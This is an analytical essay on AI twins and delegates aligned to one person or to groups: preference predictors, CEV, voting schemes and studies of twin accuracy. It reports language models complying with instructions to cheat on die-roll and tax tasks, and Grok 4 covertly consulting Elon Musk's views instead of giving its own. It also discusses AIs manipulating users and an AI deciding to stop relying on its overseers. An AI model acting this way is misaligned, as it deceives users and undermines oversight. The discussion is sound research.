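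These systems need more than better accuracy to be useful. *Patient preference predictors revisited* uses the example of intensive care for brain injuries to argue that current predictors ignore the setting, the timing and the people around the patient. A family may have to decide about S within hours of her collapse, when nobody yet knows how far she will recover, and again six months later, when the question has changed. For now, Earp and colleagues want a P4 only to support relatives and doctors, who would remain responsible for the decision.

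### Twins at work

In workplaces, the best-known twins have mostly copied a person's face and voice. In May 2025, AI avatars of the chief executives of Klarna, a payments company, and Zoom, a video-calling company, presented parts of their companies' quarterly results. They delivered prepared remarks and made no decisions. Klarna later let customers phone an AI version of its chief executive to give feedback. Such a system needs to sound like the executive and have information about the company, but it doesn't need to predict how he would settle a dispute.

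Newer services do more, though they don't always imitate a person. According to Xu and colleagues, Claude Duet checks a user's connected applications and prepares briefings between requests. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) go further towards imitation in *AI YOU Town*. They built a prototype virtual town where personal twins befriend people and offer advice, and they imagine companies hiring the twins for much less than a human would cost. In their example, the twin of a woman called Lily works as a high-school counsellor. The prototype checks for manipulation, fraud and unhealthy emotional dependence, and can issue a warning or request further verification. Students would still need to know who is responsible if the twin gave them dangerous advice.

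Xu and colleagues distinguish four things a person might permit a delegate to do: collect missing information, recommend a conclusion, approve its release and accept a new commitment. Ana could let her delegate gather staffing figures for the ward without asking her each time. If she also let it draft a recommendation to close the ward, it would still need her permission to send the recommendation to the board, and separate permission to promise the board a closing date.

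An employer also has to decide whether it wants good work or a copy of one person's judgment. Xu and colleagues imagine two analysts who make different forecasts from the same records because they weigh uncertainty differently. Both forecasts may meet professional standards, but a twin of one analyst should reproduce only that analyst's forecast. To test the twin, they would give it and the analyst comparable information on new cases and check whether the two agree. They would also compare the twin with an ordinary assistant that knows the analyst's preferences, to see whether the twin captures anything more.

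The hospital has little reason to want a faithful copy of Ana for much of her work. It employs her to run the wards well, and if software can write a better staffing plan than she can, patients gain nothing from having it imitate her mistakes. Fidelity matters more for her own choices, such as which invitations to accept or how to answer a friend. Problems arise when colleagues treat a good plan as Ana's decision because it was sent in her name and written in her style.

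Bonagiri and colleagues describe several ways this confusion causes harm. The recipient of a message may not know whether Ana or her twin wrote it. The twin may stay within a broad permission and still do something Ana wouldn't have approved in that situation. Colleagues may read its tone as her attitude. If the twin causes harm, the provider, the employer and Ana may each blame someone else. Labels and records of who approved what would reduce the confusion, but the more convincing the twin is, the easier the label is to overlook.

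### What people ask their delegates to do

The argument for limited authority depends on the assumption that people will use their control over a delegate responsibly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested part of this assumption in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, September 2025).

Many of the studies used a die-rolling task. Participants saw a die roll and reported the result, and higher reports earned them more money, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how participants instructed it. One group wrote explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a two. Another chose the examples the machine would learn from. A third set a goal on a scale from maximising accuracy to maximising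 profit.

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own rolls. When they delegated the reporting to a machine by giving it explicit rules, about 75% were honest, and when they only had to set it a goal, between 12% and 16% were. People can set a goal that favours profit without telling the machine to lie. Giving people a choice about whether to delegate didn't remove the effect.

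The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for language models or for other humans. People didn't consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked humans to. But fewer than half of the human agents carried out instructions to cheat as much as possible, whereas the models usually did. A similar gap appeared in a task about reporting income for tax. A warning that specifically prohibited cheating on the task reduced the models' compliance with instructions to cheat but usually didn't eliminate it.

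These were online experiments with small sums, and the machines weren't copies of anyone. The results still complicate the idea of following one person, because people can behave differently when they delegate than when they act themselves. A twin built from Ana's own conduct might report a bad infection rate accurately, but a delegate she told to "make the quarter look good" might follow her instruction and misreport it, where a human assistant might have refused.

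### When the decision falls on other people

If Ana's delegate understates her hospital's infection rate or closes the ward, patients bear the risk, though they had no say in the instructions she gave it. Her agreement can justify letting a delegate choose her medical treatment or manage her diary, but she can't agree on behalf of people who will have to travel an hour for care if the ward closes. The hospital may have given her authority over the ward, but that authority comes with duties to patients, and a copy of her preferences may not include those duties.

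A public chatbot affects even more people. In July 2025, soon after the AI company xAI released its model Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering contested questions. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour by asking Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". Willison's question didn't mention Musk, and he found nothing in the model's standing instructions that told it to consult Musk. He suspected that it did so because it linked its identity as Grok to xAI, and xAI to Musk.

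xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later. When someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Because it knew that xAI had made it, it looked for what the company or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company. xAI changed the standing instructions to tell Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and published the new instructions.

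According to xAI, nobody had chosen Musk as the alignment target for these questions. The model turned to his views on its own when a question didn't specify whose opinion to give. The search would have been fine if the user had asked what Musk thought, but this user had asked for Grok's view and could discover the substitution only by inspecting Grok's search history. xAI could correct the behaviour quickly because users had seen it. If the model had absorbed the same opinions in training, there would have been no search for users to notice. The fix also depends on a few sentences that xAI can change at any time.

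### What the position requires

Anyone defending limited stand-ins must say what the limits are, starting with consent. Permission to use a person's data doesn't cover everything a builder might do with it. Bonagiri and colleagues want separate permissions for collecting data, modelling the person, running simulations, acting in her name and sharing the results. Under this scheme, Diego's clinic couldn't pass its model of him to an insurer just because he had agreed to its use in his treatment. People would also need to be able to refuse a twin without losing their job or care. Earp and colleagues would prefer patients to give permission before they lose capacity, but they take no position on whether doctors may ever proceed without it.

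The delegate's permissions should also be narrow enough for the person to understand what she has handed over. Narrow permissions may discourage cheating too, since people in experiments by Köbis and colleagues cheated much less when they had to spell out what the machine should do. A limit such as "rearrange shifts within the existing budget" is safer than "improve the ward's finances", which could cover almost anything.

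Some decisions are easier to reverse than others. Ana can reschedule a cancelled meeting, and if her delegate waits two days before sending an important order, she has time to stop it. But no one can revive a patient who died after doctors withdrew treatment. For decisions like that, the delay has to come before anyone acts, and a human has to decide.

To correct her twin, a person has to be able to see what it has inferred about her, dispute it, and retire a version that no longer fits her, as well as turn the system off. Others may need to correct it too. If S's mother thinks the P4 is wrong about her daughter, the doctors should examine the evidence rather than assume the prediction is right until she disproves it.

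Finally, someone has to answer for the outcome. The surrogate and the medical team answer for a patient's care, and Ana, or whoever gave her the authority to close the ward, answers for the closure. Naming a person accomplishes little if she had no chance to stop the decision. Bonagiri and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system she didn't meaningfully control. To answer for what her delegate does, Ana needs enough time and information to overrule it.

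## The case against relying on any single person, and the group alternatives

Defenders of limited stand-ins rely on the real person to catch the stand-in's mistakes. Opponents of aligning an AI to one person think the person's own judgment may fail, and that a more powerful AI would spread the failure further.

### Safety problems in people

The computer engineer Wei Dai set out this worry in December 2018, in two short posts that now appear on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page. Dai started from two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems. A system can do well on the kind of examples it learned from and badly on others, a problem known as distribution shift. An attacker can also search for adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause errors, such as a photograph that a classifier mislabels because of changes too slight for a person to see. Dai saw no reason to think human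 values were free of similar problems. In the discussion that followed, Dai suggested that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations, and often behave badly outside it.

Dai illustrated this with the example of a player who discovers that a game on a very powerful computer has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. May the player shut it down? Does it help to save the game first, if the player never intends to resume it? Does it matter that identical creatures are living in another copy of the game? Nobody's instincts developed in a world where such questions came up. Always leaving the game running isn't a safe answer either, because it may waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

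Ana has spent decades weighing budgets against patients, so her judgment about a ward deserves some trust. But an AI that could redesign human reproduction on her instructions would be asking her about things that experience had not prepared her for.

An AI that sincerely tries to help can put a person in this position. Dai thought it might give people power faster than they could mature morally, or offer them pleasures that some part of their motivation can't resist. If they asked it for help with a philosophical question, it might give them an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Even if it honestly tried to find out what they most want, it could end up searching for the inputs on which their values give wrong answers.

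Other people's AIs might also manipulate Ana on purpose, and Dai expected attack to be easier than defence. An attacker can measure success by checking whether she has started to do what the attacker wants. Her own AI has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to write a test for that. She could cut off all contact with other people, but then she would lose the conversations that might improve her views. Dai added that someone with simple goals has an advantage in this contest over someone with complicated values and moral doubts, because simple goals are easier to protect and spread.

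This undermines a safeguard that the case for limited stand-ins depends on. An AI that accepts all of Ana's corrections will also accept those she makes after someone has manipulated her.

One of several researchers who replied to the posts thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked. Image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from, while explicit human reasoning has worked well in surroundings very different from those humans evolved in. People can also notice that a case is strange and slow down. Dai agreed that intuition and deliberate reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both sometimes err in the same direction, and that people sometimes trust one enough to override the other. Dai suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which humans had got past this defence without help from AI.

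Another reader trusted instinct more than reflection, because a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong may stop someone whose grand theory of society requires killing a class of people. If so, schemes that give a simulated person years to think could remove instinct, the more reliable check.

A more basic objection was that it's hard to see how a person's values could be mistaken if they are themselves the standard, whereas a picture has a correct label that a classifier can get wrong. The answer depends partly on metaethics. But Ana can be wrong by her own standards if she would later reject a choice for reasons she already accepts, and that covers most of Dai's examples. It doesn't cover someone whose corrupted values remain stable and who never regrets anything.

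Dai argues by analogy, without measurements. The analogy is a good reason to distrust a person's judgment far outside her experience, but we can't tell from it how far outside she has to go before her judgment fails, or how often it fails.

Dai proposed a partial remedy in which the AI's ultimate goal would refer to what a group of idealised humans would conclude, for instance emulated people living together somewhere familiar and safe, where nobody could manipulate them. Working that out directly would take too much computing at first, so the AI would begin by learning from real people, who would be a good source of hints. If those people later became corrupted, the AI could stop relying on them and work from the original goal. This protects the goal from a corrupted user, but it lets the AI decide when to stop relying on its users, which would be disastrous if it decided wrongly.

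### Bankman-Fried, Mao and the keys to the universe

Choosing the person well might be enough to keep one person's values from failing. Two commenters argued about this in 2024 under *The formal goal is a pointer*, a defence of goals such as Leake's QACI. The critic raised the cases of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who promised to give away his fortune and was later convicted of fraud, and Mao Zedong, whose Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The critic thought these men might have had the wrong values, or might have had acceptable values and made mistakes that more intelligence and time would have prevented, and asked how QACI would deal with each possibility.

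QACI's defender was 60% confident that Bankman-Fried, Mao and "just about everyone" would arrive at nearly the same values if they were rational enough. The defender attributed most human evil to overconfidence and to ignorance of ideas such as the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens, so such steps are taken too often. The defender admitted that if people's values would not converge, choosing the person would be a huge problem, and the only sure solution would be to be that person oneself. But the defender thought the likely candidates were alignment researchers, who tend to be altruistic and to care about the whole world.

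The critic answered that people could have said the same of Bankman-Fried before FTX collapsed. The defender replied, "I would honestly be pretty comfortable with maximizing SBF's CEV", meaning what he would want after ideal reflection. The critic responded, "Yikes, I'm not even comfortable maximizing my own CEV."

The critic thought a person's values might depend on her circumstances, so that she could have different values living in a normal society than she would if she controlled the universe. For example, the young, idealistic Mao should not have trusted the Mao who later ruled China. People can also be wrong about what they want. The critic's example was someone who thinks it vital to stay faithful to God, attends church every Sunday to strengthen that faith, and would happily use a superintelligent religious assistant to strengthen it further. An AI that started from this person's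 wishes might protect the belief from the reflection that was supposed to test it.

Neither commenter settled the empirical questions of whether reflection would change the minds of people like Mao and how power affects values. But even by the defender's estimate, there is a 40% chance that people would not converge, and then the choice of person would decide the future. The critic wanted to avoid that choice by designing a social process that most people could justifiably trust, and giving the AI a pointer to that process instead of to any individual.

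### Five people instead of one

The simplest process is to put several people in charge. Suppose each candidate has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of having terrible values, meaning values that would lead a powerful AI to do something catastrophic. If the hospital's AI answers only to Ana, the chance of catastrophe from her values is 5%.

Suppose Ana is joined by four colleagues, each as likely to be decent as she is, whose values are independent of hers and of one another's. The chance that all five are decent is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%, so there is a 23% chance that at least one is terrible. The chance that all five are terrible is 0.05<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 in 10 million. Depending on how the group makes decisions, it can be more than four times as dangerous as Ana alone or about 160,000 times safer.

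If any one of the five can direct the AI without the others, the chance that at least one terrible person can direct it is 23%. This is an extreme form of the unilateralist's curse, and adding people makes it worse. With 100 people, the chance is over 99%. If the group draws one member by lot and obeys that person, the chance stays at 5% however large the group is. If a majority decides, at least three of the five have to be terrible to control the AI, and the chance of that is about 0.12%. The chance falls to 3 in 10 million only if all five must agree.

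These figures depend mostly on the members' values being independent, which they rarely are in real groups. Five directors of one hospital have had similar training, and five founders of one AI company may have chosen each other for their shared outlook. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that some common influence gives all five the same values, good or terrible, and that otherwise their values are independent. This gives any two members a correlation of 0.2. The chance that all five are terrible is then 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.0000003, or about 1%, which is 32,000 times the chance under full independence.

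| How the group directs the AI | Chance that terrible values prevail if members are independent | The same chance with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member can act alone | 23% | 19% |
| One member, drawn by lot, decides | 5% | 5% |
| A majority decides | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.00003% | 1.0% |

When members' errors are correlated, requiring unanimity is hardly safer than requiring a majority, because most of the remaining risk comes from cases in which everyone goes wrong together. Adding more people of the same kind doesn't help either, since the common influence would reach all of them and leave a risk of 1% even with a thousand members. A diverse group of five can therefore be safer than a uniform group of fifty. In the extreme case, Christiano's HCH, the risk stays at 5% because thousands of copies of Ana all have the same values. Models of five different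 people may also share errors if the same language model produces them all.

Dai's argument suggests that the 5% would rise in strange situations. If each member had a 60% chance of judging an unprecedented question terribly, a majority of five independent members would get it wrong 68% of the time, so relying on Ana alone would be safer. Requiring unanimity would still reduce the chance to about 8%.

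However, if everyone must agree before the AI acts, any member can stop it, and there is a 23% chance that the group contains a terrible person. How much harm a veto does depends on what happens when the group fails to agree. Patients may lose little if the ward stays open, but if the hospital runs out of money while the group argues, a single member can demand almost anything in return for a vote.

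The calculation also treats all terrible values as alike. Three terrible members who want different terrible things might never form a majority, so the true risk under majority rule could be lower than the table's figures. The protection a group offers also depends on its members keeping joint control. If one of the five can quietly alter the AI, the first row of the table applies, whatever the written rules require.

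### Extrapolating everyone

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, proposed basing an AI's goals on the wishes of all humanity. He called the proposal coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and had become more like the people they wished to be, then act on the wishes that fit together. It would hold back where those wishes conflicted or it couldn't predict them with confidence. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to rule out an action than to take it.

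For the ward, this means the AI would estimate what Ana, her nurses and the patients an hour away would each want if they understood the hospital's finances and one another's lives, rather than count today's opinions for and against closure. If nearly all of them would come to favour a year's delay with new transport, the AI would arrange that.

Yudkowsky had moral and practical reasons for including everyone. Programmers who extrapolate only their own values let those values alone decide the future, which gives everyone else a reason to fight them for control of the AI. He noted that most revolutions that succeed in taking power then fail at being nice. A programmer with good intentions and a working superintelligence would be in a similar position.

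An early discussion of CEV includes a clever argument for the other side. If the result hardly depends on whose wishes the AI extrapolates, we lose little by extrapolating fewer people. If adding people would make the result worse by our standards, we gain by leaving them out. Either way, we should exclude people whose values differ from ours.

The argument doesn't account for the possibility that adding people would correct a mistake we can't see. Someone with corrupted values would find it just as persuasive, and would use it to exclude the people most likely to notice the corruption. Every faction can also use it, so it leads back to the fight over control that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

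Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) doesn't specify what an AI should do when people's wishes conflict. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* describes such conflicts on a small scale, in Miller's household. If conflicts among billions of people remain after reflection, the AI needs a rule for resolving them.

### Cederborg's objection

A 2016 description of CEV on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in alignment, suggested using a parliament. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a similar parliament in 2009 to help one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In the version for CEV, every human has a simulated delegate who perfectly represents their extrapolated wishes, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the AI should do. They must bargain as if the AI would decide by drawing a vote at random, although it actually counts the votes. Without this rule,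 a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argued that the rule gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt others. In his thought experiment, a tiny number of fanatics believe everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates can vote for that punishment, and all the other delegates must act as if those few votes had a real chance of winning. The heretics' delegates therefore offer a deal in which everyone votes for a lesser punishment if the fanatics give up the greater one.

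Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note now on the Arbital page, and his example shows how the bargaining works. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. An ordinary person values a good future at 1, an empty one at 0 and this hell at −100. The expected value of a random draw for her is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. An empty future, at 0, is slightly better, so her delegate should agree to let the 1% have everything, provided they leave her out of their hell.

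The deal gets worse as the threatened hell gets worse. If that hell is worth −1,000,000 to her, the random draw is worth about −9,999, and her delegate should vote for any certain punishment milder than that. Cederborg argues that the lesser punishment can be arbitrarily bad, as long as a clever AI can think of a far worse alternative. In his example, the AI creates a vast number of new minds for each heretic, makes the heretic care deeply about them, and tortures those minds.

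One reader noticed that small groups have the same problem. If five people are dividing a cake, one sadist is enough to force a bad bargain on the others. In the five-person table, drawing a member by lot looked no worse than relying on Ana. But the lottery can do far more damage when it is used as a threat in negotiations, because it gives each member influence in proportion to the harm they would do if they won.

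Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use a random draw as the starting point for bargaining. He added that people who can't reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, aren't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The flaw had been publicly visible for years before Cederborg described it, so a group rule can look fair to careful people and still have disastrous results.

One reader doubted that the case would arise in practice, because true fanatics are rare and probably nobody would still want eternal torture after reflecting on it. That reply relies on the same hope of convergence as the defence of Bankman-Fried. The reader also suggested excluding any fanatics, which would work if everyone could agree on who they are. Another objection was that bargaining only holds when each party prefers the deal to its alternatives, and a strong majority might prefer to use force on a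 small minority that threatened it. Cederborg replied that the problem is the rules themselves, whoever takes part, because they always give the most influence to the people most determined to hurt others.

The wider objection concerns an ordinary man whom Cederborg calls Steve. An AI that serves billions of people will adopt some of their preferences about Steve, including what should happen to him. Steve has no meaningful influence over which preferences it adopts, because he is only one of those billions. He therefore has no particular reason to expect the AI to help him rather than hurt him, even if it works as intended.

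Cederborg instead proposes that the AI ignore a preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for his well-being or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. Everyone gets the same protection. In the thought experiment, the fanatics lose their threat, so the heretics no longer have a reason to give in.

The rule needs careful definitions. A fanatic might sincerely believe that punishing Steve will save his soul, and so consider the punishment good for him. It's also unclear which preferences are about Steve. If he depends on Ana's ward, the board's wish to close it might count as one. If it does, every patient may have something close to a veto, which would cause the same paralysis as requiring unanimity. If it doesn't, the rule protects Steve less than it first appears to. Cederborg considers this kind of influence necessary for a good target but far from sufficient.

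His objection is not a reason to go back to relying on one person. An AI that follows Ana alone also adopts her preferences about Steve, and he has no more control over those than over humanity's. He is better off only if she happens to be kind to him.

Cederborg developed the general point in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. A reader replied that builders are unlikely to aim an AI at humanity's wishes anyway, because an AI that follows instructions is easier to make and "the people actually building the stuff" would rather have it serve their own goals. Cederborg hoped the reader was right that no AI aimed at humanity's wishes would ever exist. But if the reader is right, the likely alternative is an AI that answers to its builders, and Steve has no influence over them either.

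### Voting with models of many individuals

Some researchers have built modest systems that combine models of real people. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) used about 18 million answers from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asks which of two groups it should spare. They built a simple statistical model of each of 1.3 million people and averaged these into one summary model. The summary model can quickly choose among the options in a new dilemma, approximating a vote of all the individual models.

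A single visitor's oddities have little effect in such a system, but averaging visitors' answers does not remove prejudices that many of them share. *The Moral Machine experiment*, published in *Nature* in 2018, analyzed the website's answers and found that people tended to spare characters of higher social status. A homeless pedestrian is in Steve's position here, because a vast number of strangers have preferences about him and his own answers make no difference to the result. The visitors were also self-selected, so even a perfect vote among them would not be a vote of humanity as a whole.

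*WeBuildAI* (Lee and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a real decision faced by 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and must choose which organisation receives each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each helped to build a model of their own priorities, such as how much weight to give to distance, poverty and the time since an organisation's last delivery. They did this by comparing pairs of possible recipients or by writing down a scoring rule. For each new donation, the models vote by ranking the recipients, and a member of staff chooses from the highest-ranked ones.

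Unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, the participants could inspect their models and say whether the models represented them. The organisations that receive the food also had a say, which gave them some of the influence that Cederborg wants for Steve, but the people who eat it were represented only through those organisations. The method suits small, frequent decisions with known participants, but a superintelligent AI would affect people whom nobody could interview, including those not yet born.

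The food charity's system uses a Borda count, in which an option earns more points the higher each voter ranks it. The choice of voting rule can change the outcome even when all the voters are decent. Suppose three of Ana's five-person group rank closing the ward first, a year's delay second and keeping it open last. The other two rank the delay first, keeping the ward open second and closure last. Closure wins a majority vote by three to two. But under a Borda count that gives two points for first place and one for second, the delay wins with 7 points, against 6 for closure and 2 for keeping the ward open.

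Better rules can't remove all such difficulties. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley pointed out that ethicists have proved several impossibility theorems about what is good for a population. Every formal definition of a good outcome that meets the theorems' conditions violates some strong moral intuition. He saw this as a practical problem for AI and argued against giving a very capable AI a single utility function. If a simulated Ana gave every possible future a single score, as in Christiano's 2012 scheme, her scores would also have to violate some of those intuitions.

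### Norms that belong to the role

All these proposals aim the AI at somebody's wishes, whether one person's or everyone's. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences often fail to capture what people value. In their view, developers should align an AI with the standards appropriate to its social role, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

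Human professions work partly this way. A pharmacist who refuses to fill a dangerous prescription follows the standards of pharmacy rather than working out what the customer or humanity would want after long reflection. A hospital-planning AI could have a duty to consult patients before closing a ward, publish its reasons, and arrange other care first. Those duties would stay the same if Ana resigned, was tired, or turned out to have terrible values. Steve would also benefit, because he could point to a rule the hospital had broken instead of hoping that enough people wished him well.

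Role norms reduce the damage that one person's judgment can do, but they work best where people have had time to develop them. People have long experience of what goes wrong when doctors serve themselves, but none with a system that could run an economy or redesign a species, so the norms may be missing in the unfamiliar situations that worried Dai. Existing norms can also be unjust, and the most powerful people usually have the most influence in negotiating new ones.

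The critic of QACI asked for a social process that people could justifiably trust, but this raises a similar difficulty, since somebody has to judge whether a process deserves trust. Dai has since written that progress here seems to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to do it well. The breakthrough would have to produce an account of the right way to reflect on values that everyone would find convincing. Dai also sees morality as largely a contest for status. People are reluctant to admit this, because they tend to lose status by admitting that they hold a moral view to gain it. Public deliberation may therefore reward the values that people gain most from professing, and a group that reasons together could share that bias whatever its size.

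## How closely today's simulations match the people they copy

A vote among models of Ana and four colleagues represents those five people only if each model answers as the person it copies would. A twin that advises Ana's board, or a delegate that sends orders for her, also needs to respond as she would. Researchers have compared twins with thousands of real people, mostly on survey questions, and the twins look much more accurate on some measures than on others.

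### Scoring a twin

Accuracy measures how far the twin's answer is from the person's. For answers on a scale, researchers usually calculate it like this:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range)

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the two answers, and the range is the largest distance the scale allows. If Ana rates her support for closing small wards at 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin predicts 4, the error is 2 and the range is 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. When the options have no order, accuracy is the share of answers that match.

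This is a generous score. If people's answers are spread evenly along a slider from 0 to 100, a program that always answers 50 will be off by 25 points on average and score 0.75 without any information about anyone.

Correlation across people measures how well the twins' answers distinguish one person from another. It is high when people who give higher answers to a question have twins that also give higher answers, and zero when the two sets of answers are unrelated. If Ana and two other directors answer 3, 4 and 5 on the seven-point scale and all three twins answer 4, the twins' accuracy is 0.89, but the board couldn't use them to learn which director is keenest on closures. If the twins instead answer 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1 but accuracy drops to 0.67, so a good forecast of Ana's own answer needs both high correlation and high accuracy.

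People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, so researchers use each person's test-retest consistency as a ceiling for the twin's accuracy. Many divide the twin's accuracy by this consistency and call the result normalised accuracy, which equals 1 when the twin predicts the person's answers as well as she repeats them. An excellent model of her usual opinion could exceed this ceiling, because her earlier answers contain random error. Normalised accuracy also doesn't show how well random guessing would have done.

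### The Stanford interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported the result that did most to make twins look promising. In this first version of the study, twins of 1,052 Americans each received the transcript of a two-hour interview with the person they copied. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, the twins gave the person's answer 68.85% of the time, while the people repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 85%, which later papers often quote.

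The questions had 3.7 options on average, so random guesses would have matched 27% of the time. The twins closed about 77% of the gap between random guessing and people's own consistency. The interview clearly helped, but models that received only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology still closed about 57% of the gap, with a normalised accuracy of 71%.

The figures changed as the researchers revised the study. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a version in which normalised accuracy was 83% with interviews alone, 86% with interviews plus survey answers, and 74% with demographics.

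The twins did less well in five economic games, which included deciding how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. Their choices had a correlation of 0.66 with people's choices, while people's own retest correlation was 0.99. The twins' average error was no smaller with the interview than with demographics alone. Even the 0.66 may overstate the twins' accuracy, because Park and colleagues calculated correlations across the questions each person answered, so a twin could score well by predicting which questions get high answers from everybody.

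The twins also took part in five published experiments. People and twins both reproduced the same four of the original results. In three of those four, the effect was three to nine times as large among twins as among people. That could happen if the twins answered too much alike, because researchers measure an effect's size relative to how much individuals vary.

### Nineteen studies at Columbia

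The General Social Survey is old and public, so a language model may have learned the usual answers from its training text. Peng, Gui and colleagues used newer material in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (2025), which also circulated as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* and appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. They ran 19 studies, many of them newly designed, and published their plans before collecting the data. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a news article or apply for a job. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with one person's answers to 500 earlier questions.

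The twins' average accuracy was 0.748. When people from the same pool were retested, they matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 0.817, so the twins reached 92% of that figure. But random answers would have scored 0.629. The twins therefore closed (0.748 − 0.629) ÷ (0.817 − 0.629), or about 63%, of the gap between random answers and people's own retest accuracy.

| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy | Share of the distance from random to retest |
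|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0% |
| The model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 56% |
| The model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 62% |
| The twin with the full record | 0.748 | 63% |
| The person's own earlier answer (different tasks) | 0.817 | 100% |

Participants answered the new studies only once, so the retest figure comes from different tasks. Toubia and colleagues had measured it earlier by repeating a set of psychology experiments and a pricing exercise. If people's views on the new topics are less stable than their answers in those tasks, 63% understates how well the twins did. On Toubia and colleagues' tasks, where all the figures come from the same questions, random answers scored 59.2%, twins 71.7% and people's retest 81.7%, which puts the twins 56% of the way from random answers to the retest.

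Kinzinger and Hartmann report an accuracy of 0.734 for the model with an empty description, so almost nine-tenths of the twins' gain over random answers required no knowledge of the person. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance.

The full record helped the twins tell people apart. On a question about feeling a lack of control, it raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, although accuracy hardly changed (0.892 to 0.907). Across all outcomes, however, the correlation averaged only 0.197. At that level, assuming roughly bell-shaped answers, a guess based on the twins about which of two random participants gave the higher answer would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

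Conventional methods also did poorly. A standard machine-learning model needed about 180 other people's answers to the same question to match the twins, and with 650 its correlation was still below 0.29. Peng and colleagues suspect that correlations much above 0.3 may be unrealistic with this kind of data.

### Five distortions

In the published version, Peng and colleagues name five ways the twins distort people: insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias, ideological biases and hyper-rationality.

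Insufficient individuation means that the twins resemble one another too closely. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Stereotyping is a related fault, in which a twin relies on what is typical of the person's group. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman would, not as the particular woman it copies. Representation bias means that the twins copy some groups better than others. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Ana's twin might therefore be more accurate than many of her patients' twins, in which case a vote among all the twins would represent her better than it represented those patients.

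The twins were ideologically biased towards trusting other people and technology. They accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than their humans did, and were more willing to pay higher taxes for universal improvements in healthcare. They also matched their humans less closely on political questions in general. In Toubia and colleagues' survey, about 45% of people supported deporting more immigrants who were in the United States illegally, compared with 26% of twins. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia, reports that more detailed descriptions of a person can push simulated answers further in a progressive direction.

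Hyper-rationality means that the twins know too much and reason too well. Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations. About 10% of the people gave the correct answer, 54, compared with 98.8% of the twins. The researchers also described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. Ana's twin could similarly misjudge a patient's choice, or Ana's own reluctance to cause harm directly.

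Peng and colleagues think many of these errors probably come from the language model that all the twins share. If so, a vote among twins of five different directors would be less safe than it looks, because the twins could make the same errors. Experts can't easily correct for the errors either. When the researchers asked scholars and managers to predict five experimental effects, the range of their estimates included the true effect among people in all five cases, but the effect among twins in only two.

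### Separating Ana from the average director

A twin can score well by predicting what most people would say. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) split people's answers into parts to find out how much of the score reflected the individual.

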